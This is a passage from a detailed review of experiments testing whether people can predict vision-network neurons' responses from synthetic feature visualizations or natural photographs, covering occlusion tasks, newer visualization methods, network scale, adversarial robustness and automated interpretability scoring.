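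This argument also applies to natural exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently close to those peaks. Their theory therefore explains why neither natural nor synthetic images guarantee accurate predictions of a neuron's behavior, but it can't explain why people do better with natural ones.

### Why people succeed anyway

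Participants predicted correctly 82 or 92 per cent of the time, although according to the theory correct prediction can't be guaranteed. This is partly because their task was easier than the one in the theory. They compared two photographs from opposite ends of the ranking instead of predicting the activation of an arbitrary one. The theory also concerns the worst case. For every unit that someone predicts correctly, there is a possible function with the same extremes for which the same method fails, but a real network may not contain that function.

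Geirhos and colleagues compare this to a "no free lunch" result: an observer who does better than chance on some functions must do worse on others. That is true over all possible functions, but the units in the experiments came from one network that had learned from photographs, and most were chosen at random. The high scores are evidence that people's assumptions, such as that similar photographs produce similar activations, fit this network reasonably well near the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how often training produces units that violate these assumptions, and they note that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

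If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should do better on units that behave more simply. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had already measured people's scores with synthetic references. They ran gradient ascent from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the path turned from one step to the next. People tended to score higher on units whose paths turned less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and scores). But the correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and the path's distance from a straight line, another measure of simplicity, was unrelated to the scores. They rightly call the evidence preliminary, since only one of several attempts succeeded.

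They advise using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always looking at dataset images as well. A synthetic image may suggest that a unit responds to muzzles, but the evidence for that has to come from the unit's activations on other images.

### Newer synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested only the 2017 method and say that other methods might give different results. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces another, MACO. An image can be broken down into waves of different widths, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at values typical of natural images and optimises only the positions, which prevents gradient ascent from filling the picture with fine-grained noise.

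Its human experiment compared MACO, the 2017 method and no visualization. Participants saw the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and predicted the network's response. They did better with MACO than with the 2017 method, whose results didn't differ significantly from those with no visualization. So a better visualization method can improve people's predictions. But no group saw natural exemplars, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO would help as much as they do.

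To visualise a unit inside the network, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, first collect the patches of real photographs that activate it most. Then, rather than maximising the unit's activation, they optimise a synthetic image until the activations it produces in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those produced by the patches. This discourages patterns that repeat all over the image, because they would cause too many high activations. They also weight the activations by how relevant they are to the unit, so that grass behind a bird doesn't end up in the picture of a unit that detects beaks. They report that their images were more understandable than those of earlier synthetic methods on several measures, including a study with human participants.

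This approach addresses the processing difference that Geirhos and colleagues found, because it is designed to make the synthetic image resemble photographs in the earlier layers. For the same reason, a good result on their layer-by-layer check would be less impressive for VITAL than for a method that wasn't designed to produce that resemblance. VITAL also shares the weakness of top-activating images. If the patches at the top of unit 212's ranking all show dogs, nothing in the method will make the synthetic image show a car.

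## Can people predict how editing an image changes a neuron's response?

Someone can pick the terrier over the suspension bridge without knowing which part of the terrier activates unit 212. More photographs of dogs wouldn't help her find out, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) lists this ambiguity among the difficulties of explaining neurons with dataset images.

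*Feature Visualization* argues that creating synthetic images by optimisation separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely tend to accompany them. If this is right, a viewer who sees a synthetic image containing only eyes should be able to predict that covering a terrier's eyes will lower the activation and that covering its paws won't.

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict how editing an image changes a neuron's response. Comments from reviewers and audiences on Borowski and colleagues' experiments prompted the study.

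### Covering part of a photograph

Each trial starts with a photograph $x$ that strongly activates the unit. A program covers a square of 90 by 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and tries every possible position $p$. It keeps the two copies with the highest and the lowest activation:

$$p_{\text{high}} = \arg\max_p A_k(x_p), \qquad p_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_p A_k(x_p)$$

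Here $x_p$ is the photograph with the square at position $p$. The participant sees the original and both copies, and picks the copy that she thinks activates the unit more. If the photograph shows a terrier on a lawn, the square might cover the terrier's face in one copy and a patch of grass in the other. If her reference images suggest that the unit responds to faces, she picks the copy in which the face is still visible.

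The 18 units came from nine layers of InceptionV1. For each unit, the query photographs were among the 20, out of about 600,000, that activated it most, and the natural references ranked just below them. The references rarely belonged to the same ImageNet category as the query photograph, so participants couldn't rely on matching categories.

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and assigned 50 to each of five conditions. One group saw synthetic references, another saw natural ones, and a third saw five natural and four synthetic images, which is close to how researchers often work. A fourth saw natural images blurred everywhere except in one square, placed to keep the activation as high as possible. The last group saw no references. The paper's two first authors also answered every trial in every condition, as experts.

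The researchers fixed five exclusion rules before collecting data. Workers had to get a block of practice trials entirely right within five attempts and answer at least two of three deliberately easy trials correctly. They also had to choose each side at least once, spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions, and take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes to finish. The rules were looser for the group without references, whose practice trials had no obvious right answer. The analysis includes 250 of the 323 workers who took part.

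### A small gain from every kind of reference

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two experts | Workers' time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Natural and synthetic | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Natural, blurred except for one square | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The margins are two standard errors. For synthetic references, the abstract of the published paper gives 68 ± 4 per cent, while its results section and the abstract on the project page give 67 ± 4. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

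Among the crowd workers, only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images therefore carry some information about how an edit will change a neuron's response, but they showed no advantage over ordinary photographs. A small advantage could have gone undetected, since the margins of error on the two scores allow for a true difference of about five points in either direction.

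The gain from having references at all was about seven points. To get a sense of its size, imagine that the references settle the answer in a share $k$ of the trials, and that people otherwise do as well as they would without them:

$$k + 0.60\,(1-k) = 0.67$$

Then $k$ is about 0.18, so the references would have settled fewer than one trial in five.

Carelessness among the crowd workers is an unlikely explanation, because the experts, who had designed the task, did only one to six points better. That gap may overstate the benefit of expertise, since the experts saw the same photographs again in each condition. On the task without edits, where the queries were two different photographs, crowd workers also did well, scoring 84 per cent with natural references and 65 per cent with synthetic ones.

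That 19-point lead for natural references disappeared when both queries were copies of the same photograph. The two experiments used different numbers of units, so the comparison isn't exact. But the result is what one would expect if natural references had helped mainly by letting people match one kind of photograph to another, which doesn't work when both queries show the same subject.

Most surprisingly, people did no better with the blurred references, even though the blurring showed which part of each reference photograph did most to activate the unit. The blur may have made the images hard to read, as the long response times suggest. Or people may have seen which part mattered in the references but been unable to find its counterpart in a new photograph.

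### Right answers without knowledge of the unit

The group without references was right 60 per cent of the time, although it knew nothing about the units. Photographs often have an obvious subject, and people can guess that hiding it will matter more than hiding the background. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how far such guesses go by scoring four strategies that ignore the unit entirely:

| Strategy | Picks the copy in which the square | Correct |
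|---|---|---|
| Centre | is further from the middle | 49% |
| Main object | hides less of the most prominent object | 63% |
| Variance | hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky | 63% |
| Saliency | hides the area people are less likely to look at | 61% |

The saliency choices came from a program that predicts where people look. For the main-object strategy, three of the researchers judged by eye which object was most prominent. They often couldn't tell, and in those cases the calculation used a random choice.

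The figure of 63 per cent is an average of the three judges' separate scores. When the researchers took a majority vote instead, the main-object strategy reached 70 per cent, more than any group of crowd workers achieved with references. That comparison flatters the strategy, because a vote cancels individual slips and the workers' scores are averages over individuals. But the vote had no clear answer in 58 of the 180 trials, where a random choice is right half the time. In the other 122, it must have been right about 80 per cent of the time:

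$$\frac{0.70 \times 180 - 0.50 \times 58}{122} \approx 0.80$$

When a photograph has a clear main object, the choice that leaves that object visible is usually correct for these units, whatever they respond to.

A participant who relies on this strategy would give the same answers about unit 212 as about any other unit for which she saw the same two copies. She is probably right that many of the network's units respond to prominent objects, since it learned to categorise photographs by what they show, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that their saliency result can be read this way. But an answer that doesn't depend on the unit can't support a label for that unit. If hiding a dog's head would lower the activation of most units, a researcher who correctly predicts that it will lower the activation of her "dog face" unit has learned little about that unit.

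### How much do people agree?

If people were using such general assumptions, they should often agree with one another, even when they are wrong. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the two options are chosen equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.28 means they agreed on 64 per cent of trials. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

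| References | Kappa between two participants | Kappa with the saliency strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Natural | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Natural and synthetic | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Blurred | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.32 |

These values are fairly low. The lowest, for people who saw synthetic references, is about what we would expect if everyone had a 67 per cent chance of being right on each trial and made mistakes independently, which would give a kappa of $(2 \times 0.67 - 1)^2$, or 0.12. People with synthetic references were right as often as those with natural ones, but they agreed with each other less. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to natural images and so take more consistent information from them.

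Without references, people agreed with each other much more than their accuracy would predict. If they were right 60 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, kappa would be only 0.04. Some trials were surely easier than others, which raises agreement, but even if some had been obvious to everyone and the rest pure guesswork, kappa could have reached only about 0.20. The observed kappa of 0.28 suggests that most people picked the same wrong copy on some photographs. They seem to have shared assumptions about which parts of a photograph matter, and the unit sometimes responded to something else.

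### Differences between units

Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference. For most units it was close to 50 per cent or slightly above, and for a few it was high. One of the easiest units seemed to respond to yellow and black together, a pattern that people could see in both the references and the queries. People did clearly worse than guessing on one unit in an early layer, where neither the reference images nor the queries made it clear what the unit responded to. A researcher therefore can't use the 67 per cent average to judge how far to trust her own prediction about a particular unit.

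People also tended to do better when the choice of square made more difference to the activation. The researchers measured this relative to the activation of the original photograph:

$$D = \frac{A_k(x_{p_{\text{high}}}) - A_k(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{A_k(x)}$$

If a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole photograph, such as gravel, a square leaves most of the texture visible wherever it is placed. $D$ is then small, and even a person who knows exactly what the unit responds to will struggle to choose. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to uninformative edits rather than poor explanations.

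### How precise is a square?

The square's sides were 40 per cent as long as the photograph's, so it covered about 16 per cent of the picture. In a photograph of a whole dog, it could easily hide the eyes, the muzzle and the ears together. The experiment could then show whether people know that the head matters, but not whether they know that the eyes matter and the rest of the face doesn't. Yet Zimmermann and colleagues use the difference between an eye and a whole dog's face as their example of why synthetic images might help.

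They acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part of the image that drives the unit. A finer edit might reveal an advantage of synthetic images that this one did not. Even so, synthetic images that isolate the cause of a unit's activation should also help people predict the effects of coarse edits. For example, someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes would know to keep the head visible.

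A square also adds a flat patch with four sharp edges to the picture. To check whether this made the photographs too unnatural, the researchers compared the network's five most likely categories before and after covering. These overlapped for 97.8 per cent of the images. This result is reassuring about the classifier's final answer, but less so about a unit in an early layer, which might respond to the square's edges. Both copies contain a square of the same size, which should cancel part of any such effect.

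The participants also had only two edits to choose from. A researcher who wants to explain a unit has to think of a revealing edit herself, and this experiment didn't test that ability.

### Do better synthetic images help?

MACO, the method that gives synthetic images some of the statistics of natural photographs, did help people predict the effect of an edit. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* describes an experiment in September 2023 with 191 participants. The researchers excluded 17 who did significantly worse than guessing and analysed the other 174.

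Participants saw reference images made with the 2017 method, with MACO, or with MACO plus a transparency mask, or they saw no reference images. The mask fades out the areas that the optimisation hardly changed. Everyone judged output-layer units from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Each unit stands for one category, such as "peacock" or "broccoli".

In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had in 2021. Participants who saw no references still chose correctly 83 per cent of the time. The answer was often obvious because the square that kept the activation highest covered only background. For the main experiment, the researchers moved that square onto an object of another category in the same photograph, or onto a different part of the same object. If a photograph shows a peacock and a llama, for example, one copy hides the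 peacock and the other hides the llama, and the participant has to know which animal the unit responds to.

The pilot is further evidence that a high score may have little to do with the explanation. The 83 per cent is well above the 60 per cent that people without references reached in 2021, probably because output units stand for whole objects, while many units inside a network respond to textures or parts.

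The researchers report the main results as differences in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and a difference of $\beta$ in log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. The last column below shows what each difference would mean if people without references were right 60 per cent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration:

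| References | Log-odds compared with none | Odds multiplied by | Correct, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both kinds of MACO image were significantly better than the 2017 method and did not differ significantly from each other. This study found no significant benefit from the 2017 method, while the 2021 study did. The two results are compatible, because the estimate in this study is positive and would correspond to a gain of about six points from this starting level. Across all conditions, people found the vision transformer harder to predict than the other two networks.

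The exclusion rule makes the size of the benefit somewhat uncertain. If everyone had guessed, fewer than 5 per cent of participants would have scored low enough to be excluded, but about 9 per cent did. Some may have misunderstood the question, while others may have consistently chosen the wrong object. If many of those who chose the wrong object were in the group without references, excluding them raised that group's score and made the synthetic images look less useful than they were.

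MACO's success was also on a narrower question than the one about eyes and faces. A participant can choose between the peacock and the llama just by recognising a peacock in the synthetic image. Trials with two parts of the same object require more, but the reported results combine both kinds. A unit inside the network is a harder case because nobody knows in advance what it means.

More realistic images may even make some causes of a neuron's response harder to see. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that strongly constraining images to look realistic brings back misleading correlations, because things that usually occur together also appear together in realistic images. MACO's developers concede that an image may have to look unlike a photograph to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant feature.

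### Newer experiments and finer edits

In 2025, Görgün and colleagues used the occlusion task to test VITAL, their method for making a synthetic image produce activations like those of real photographs. Their 42 participants judged four output units and nine units inside ResNet-50:

| Method | Output units | Units inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
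| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

Participants were also most confident with VITAL. But the study compared the methods only with one another, not with showing people no references, so it is unclear how much any of them helped. Given the 83 per cent in the MACO pilot, a score of 90 per cent on output units is not impressive by itself. The differences between methods are also small. The percentages for units inside the network fit 126 answers per method, which would put VITAL eight correct answers ahead of MACO, and MACO two ahead of the 2017 method.

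For units inside a network, people scored 87 per cent with the 2017 method here and 67 per cent in 2021. The network, units and participants all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. But it does show that a score on one version of the task can't be used to predict how well people would do on another.

Image-editing models now allow more precise edits than a square patch. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) uses them to study the human brain. To test whether a brain region responds to human faces, a language model proposes ten small changes to a photograph, such as removing the face or replacing it with an animal's. An image-editing model makes the changes, and a separate program checks the results. Another model then predicts the brain's response to each edited picture, so the method doesn't take new brain measurements.

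The same kind of edit could produce test images for unit 212, such as a terrier with its eyes removed and its muzzle intact, or a dog-shaped cushion with fur and no face. No experiment so far seems to have tested whether people can predict how a unit will respond to such edits. An editing model that removes a face may also change the lighting or the background, and the unit might respond to that change instead.

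## Are neurons in larger or adversarially robust models easier to predict?

Many of the prediction experiments used GoogLeNet, a network that was almost ten years old by 2023. People's trouble with its units could be specific to that network, and units in a larger or differently trained network might be easier to understand. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested both possibilities by giving people the forced-choice task for nine networks.

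### Why larger networks might have clearer units

Scale might make neurons easier to predict for two reasons. First, features share units in superposition because a network has fewer units than features, so more features could have their own unit in a larger network. Second, networks trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's. These networks may rely on the same features as people, who should then recognise what the units respond to.

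Neither argument is conclusive. A larger network may use its extra units to represent more features, so that just as many features have to share units. A network can also make the same mistake as a person for a different reason.

### Why robust networks might have clearer pictures

Adversarial robustness might help mainly with synthetic images. A robust network doesn't respond to many of the noise-like patterns that gradient ascent finds in an ordinary one, so gradient ascent should have to produce something a person can see.

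Engstrom and colleagues showed how differently the two kinds of network behave. Let $R(x)$ be the list of activations that an image $x$ produces in the layer before the output. They took one photograph, $x_1$, and searched for the change $\delta$ that brings its activations as close as possible to those of an unrelated photograph, $x_2$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|$$

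Suppose $x_1$ shows a dog and $x_2$ a ship. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the search finds an image that still looks like the dog but produces nearly the same activations as the ship. Every unit in that layer then responds to this dog much as it does to the ship, which is a problem for anyone labelling the units.

For a robust ResNet-50, the altered image came to resemble the ship. When the researchers limited the size of the change, the search got close to the ship's activations only when the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. Training against tiny changes had therefore affected how the network responds to large ones. The method also recovered recognisable images for photographs from categories the network had never seen.

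In the robust network, unregularised visualizations of a single unit showed the same concept when started from different images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. In the ordinary network, the visualizations often looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image.

The match with test photographs suggests that the concept wasn't just an artifact of the method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel included a robust network to test whether such pictures also help people predict a unit's responses.

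### Nine networks and 767 units

They chose networks that differ in several ways:

| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Number of adjustable weights | from GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width, depth and type of building block | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on a million ImageNet photographs, and CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million images with captions |
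| Adversarial training | an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 |

For each network, they chose 84 units by repeatedly drawing a random layer and then a random unit from that layer. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more units. Crowd workers did the same task as in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, either all natural or all synthetic. Each worker judged 40 units, and each unit received 30 answers per condition.

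With the harder trials included, the dataset covers 767 units and 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people. Zimmermann and colleagues used only 76,000 of the responses and discarded the other 43 per cent, which failed at least one quality check. The checks covered practice trials, deliberately obvious trials, the time people took and whether they kept choosing the same position on the screen, so the scores describe people who understood the task and paid attention. The researchers did not remove people for doing badly on the other trials, a practice that could have inflated the scores.

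They also had to avoid favouring GoogLeNet with the synthetic images, since earlier researchers had tuned the settings for that network. For every unit, a program searched for the setting that most strongly favoured varied images while still activating the unit at least as much as any photograph did. The researchers found no method they trusted for vision transformers, so they tested synthetic images on only seven of the nine networks.

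### No benefit from scale

With natural references, people were correct about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and no other network scored higher than GoogLeNet. The newest designs, ViT and ConvNeXt, scored lower than GoogLeNet, though most differences between pairs of networks were not significant. Training on 400 times as many images didn't raise the average either.

The results also count against the argument from human-like decisions, because networks whose decisions more closely resembled people's did not have more predictable units. More accurate networks did not have more predictable units with natural references either, and they tended to score lower with synthetic references.

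More training data may have changed where the predictable units are. In the CLIP networks, scores rose towards the later layers, with rank correlations between depth and score of 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the vision transformer. The correlations were much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet, and only 0.09 in the robust ResNet-50. Someone who studied only the last layers of a CLIP network might therefore conclude that scale had helped, and miss that the early layers had become harder to predict.

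The study could have missed a small benefit. In a pilot with members of the laboratory, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If that holds for the main experiment, the difference between two networks' averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{84}+\frac{0.15^2}{84}} \approx 0.023$$

The test could easily miss a true difference of four points, and could miss a larger one once it corrects for comparing 36 pairs of networks. The researchers had planned for differences of ten points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. Their results make it unlikely that scale gives a benefit of that size.

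Raw scores are also an imperfect basis for comparing networks, because how well people do without an explanation may differ between networks, and the 2023 experiment had no group without references to measure this. When Colin and colleagues measured how well people do by elimination alone, scores were about six points higher for a ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer. If the 2023 trials had a similar gap, ViT scored lower partly because its weakly activating references made it harder to eliminate the wrong query.

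### The robust ResNet-50

With synthetic references, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and the difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also did significantly better on the robust network than on every other network tested with synthetic images except GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues plot these scores but don't give exact values.

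The researchers report no such gain with natural references. The robust network scored about 80 per cent, like the others, and the researchers conclude that no training scheme they tested made units more interpretable in general. Even for the robust network, natural references remained far more helpful than synthetic ones.

It seems more likely that adversarial training led gradient ascent to produce better pictures of the units, which were about as hard to predict as before, than that it made the units simpler. If the units had become simpler, people should have done better with photographs too, since at 80 per cent they had room to improve. Human predictions therefore give some support to Engstrom and colleagues' hope for clearer visualizations, but the results give a researcher no reason to prefer those visualizations to photographs.

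The 84 units in the human experiment came from layers throughout the network, whereas the units that Engstrom and colleagues visualised came from the layer just before the output. The benefit of robustness for synthetic images therefore extends beyond that layer, although an average over all 84 units doesn't show how it varies with depth.

The study tested only one robust network, so it can't establish that adversarial training caused that network's higher score. Robust networks usually classify ordinary photographs somewhat less accurately, and less accurate networks in this study tended to score higher with synthetic images. GoogLeNet, the only network that the robust ResNet-50 didn't significantly outscore, had no adversarial training. The robust network's advantage might therefore come from whatever makes less accurate networks easier to visualise. To separate the two explanations, researchers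 would have to compare several robust networks, trained against changes of different sizes, with ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

The result also comes from only one design and one kind of perturbation. The 30 answers for each of 84 units make the average for this network fairly precise, but it is the only robust network tested. No later experiment seems to have repeated the human comparison with other robust networks.

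People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy when they used synthetic reference images. Confident answers were more often right than unconfident ones for two networks at most, compared with almost every network when people used natural images.

### Photographs from further down the ranking

The 80 per cent figure comes from the easiest version of the task. For each unit, the experimenters used the 180 most activating photographs as references and took the strongly activating queries from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating queries in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

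To find out how much of this success depended on extreme images, they repeated the experiment with less extreme queries for the ordinary ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. The references stayed at the two ends of the ranking. In a dataset of a million photographs, the strongly activating queries would come from roughly these places:

| Difficulty | Source of the strongly activating query | Place in the ranking |
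|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the references | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 10,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 50,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 150,000 |

With natural references, scores fell sharply between easy and medium and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic references, which the researchers tried at only one harder level, people did little better than guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues again show the scores only in a chart. They call medium "only slightly more difficult", which is fair if difficulty is measured in percentiles, but 99 per cent of photographs lie below that point. The 80 per cent score therefore applies only to a few hundred photographs at the very top and bottom, and people do worse even with photographs still in the top few per cent.

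A researcher also can't use the easy version to find units that will remain predictable. Almost every unit became harder to predict as the queries became less extreme, but the size of the drop was only weakly related to the unit's score on the easy trials. A unit that everyone predicts correctly on the most extreme queries may be as hard to predict on less extreme ones as a unit that people found difficult from the start.

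By mistake, the experimenters tested only 63 of the 80 units at every difficulty level. Scores also fell rapidly among those 63, so the decline isn't explained by changes in which units were tested.

The harder trials could be unfair if a unit responds to different things at different activation levels. If it responds to snow at the top of its range and to dogs lower down, people who see only snow among the references can't know about the dogs. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the distribution of activations for 15 units. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and infer that the easy and harder queries probably reflect similar behaviour.

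The inference is weak. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, but the harder trials used the two ResNets. More importantly, a smooth distribution doesn't show that the photographs in it have anything in common. Overlapping activations for snow and dogs can form a single smooth curve. Oikarinen and Weng's unit 136, which responds to both skiing and dogs, also came from a ResNet-50.

But even if the objection is right, people still often can't predict a unit's weaker activations from what they learn from its top images. The objection only changes the explanation for that failure.

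Some of the decline may occur because the difference between the two queries can become hard to see as their activations get closer. If a unit measures how much fur a picture contains, a photograph at the 85th percentile might have only a patch of fur in one corner, and even someone who knows exactly what the unit does could overlook it. The scores don't separate such oversights from mistakes about the concept.

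### A program that does the task

The 2023 experiment with human participants cost about 12,000 dollars and covered a tiny fraction of the units in nine networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that does the same task by comparing images.

The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For a query image $q$, it computes the average similarity to the strongly activating references $E_+$ and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating references $E_-$:

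$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E_+} f(q,e) - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E_-} f(q,e)$$

Here $f$ is DreamSim's similarity. The program then compares the strongly activating query $q_+$ with the weakly activating one, $q_-$, and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(\Delta(q_+)-\Delta(q_-))}}$$

The constant $c$ sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. In the terrier and suspension bridge example, with invented numbers, the terrier's average similarity is 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so its $\Delta$ is 0.20. The bridge's similarities are 0.25 and 0.35, so its $\Delta$ is −0.10. The two $\Delta$ values differ by 0.30, which gives a probability of 0.86 when $c = 6$. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

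The researchers set the one free constant using 5 per cent of the units with human scores. Average machine and human scores correlated at 0.98 across the networks and conditions of the 2023 dataset, and scores for individual units correlated at 0.80. Human scores from 30 answers are noisy, and the highest correlation one could expect for individual units, estimated by simulation, was 0.82.

They also tested the program on units that people hadn't yet judged. In GoogLeNet and an ordinary ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. The program predicted scores of 99 per cent for the high-scoring units in both networks, and 63 and 59 per cent for the low-scoring ones. The scores of 236 new participants came close to these predictions, with a correlation of 0.85. This is stronger evidence than a match with old data, because the researchers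 made the predictions before collecting the answers.

The program only measures whether a query looks more like one set of pictures than the other. It has no labels such as "dog" or "lighthouse", and it never forms a hypothesis about what activates the unit. If this is enough to predict human scores almost as well as their noise allows, a high human score may require only matching by appearance. People could be doing something more sophisticated that happens to succeed on the same units, but the score alone gives no evidence that they are.

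### Results for 835 networks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using natural references. They estimated that the same experiment with people would have cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored similarly in every network, so the differences came mostly from the worst ones. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored just above 0.5 and that people would probably find almost impossible to predict.

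Networks with higher classification accuracy had slightly lower average scores, meaning their units were less predictable on this measure. The correlations between accuracy and score were about −0.5 to −0.6. The nine networks of 2023 had shown no such relation with natural references, but nine are too few to reliably establish a correlation of this size.

The superposition argument got some support. Units in wider convolutional and linear layers tended to score higher, as expected if features there share units less often. The researchers take this as a hint that widening layers might help, even though adding more layers doesn't. They caution that width is correlated with other factors, such as depth. They also computed the correlations from averages of a few groups of layers, which hides most of the variation.

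Scores also changed unexpectedly during training. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above 0.5, apparently because many of its units depend on colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then fell for most of the remaining 99 passes while accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score can mean that a unit does something simple, and a network with higher scores hasn't necessarily learned concepts closer to ours.

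The 835 networks include the robust ResNet-50 and a few others trained with adversarial examples, but the main results don't compare robust networks as a group with ordinary ones. The program would make that comparison quick, since it scores a whole network in less than an hour on average on one graphics card. It also works with synthetic references, for which its averages correlated at 0.95 with people's. Researchers could check whether the 2023 advantage holds across many robust networks, and whether it remains when the networks are matched for accuracy.

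They would still need some human answers, because a program validated mostly on ordinary networks could be wrong about unusual pictures. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also warn that a network trained to raise the score might learn units whose top images look alike, while its decisions remain as hard to understand as before.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes the automatic approach further by measuring several properties separately. It converts a unit's example images into representations of their meaning, then calculates how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several distinct meanings. It also compares these measures with human judgments in user studies. A unit like 212 may score well in the forced-choice task, but the measure of multiple meanings could flag it, though only if the example images include the cars.

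## What do human labels establish about a robust classifier's neurons?

A classifier that recognises ducks partly by the water around them may fail on a duck in a car park. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for such cues in hundreds of ImageNet categories, using neurons in a robust ResNet-50 and crowd workers' judgments of what those neurons respond to. Their dataset and their conclusions about other networks depend on those judgments.

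### Neurons as detectors of visual attributes

Singla, Nushi and colleagues introduced the approach in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) to describe the conditions under which a classifier fails. The usual method is to pay people to tag every photograph with attributes such as "has a buckle", but this is expensive for a million photographs, and people may not think of the attributes that affect the network's predictions. Singla and colleagues used neurons as the tags instead. In one example, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 31 per cent of the purses in the training set, but 42 per cent of those for which a "buckle" neuron had a low activation.

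The neurons are averaged channels in the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, just before the category scores. The researchers chose a robust network because its visualizations are recognisable, which Engstrom and colleagues found for this layer. Heatmaps of robust networks also more closely match what people see in an image. When the classifier under investigation is a different network, the researchers treat the neurons as attributes of the data and not necessarily as part of that classifier's representation. They are then using each neuron to measure what photographs contain, so its label has to be right about photographs.

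To check whether people could understand the neurons, researchers showed 1,200 visualizations to 312 crowd workers. For more than 800 of these, the workers' average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3 out of 5. But workers could find a neuron easy to describe and still disagree about what it showed. One visualization listed as easy came from a neuron for scuba divers. Its short descriptions included "glowing faces", "monkey-like" and "tube or human", and their average similarity, computed from word meanings, was zero. Longer descriptions were somewhat more similar.

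Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft also tried the method, each on two groups of images. Four couldn't describe the neurons for one of their groups, in some cases because a neuron seemed to represent several things, such as sky and wires. Another participant noticed that the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas.

### How a neuron gets its label

The penultimate layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every category. Singla and Feizi therefore chose five per category, using the way the network computes its scores. The score for category $i$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations $r_j(x)$ plus a constant, so a neuron's average contribution to it is

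$$IV_{i,j} = w_{i,j}\,\bar r_j(i)$$

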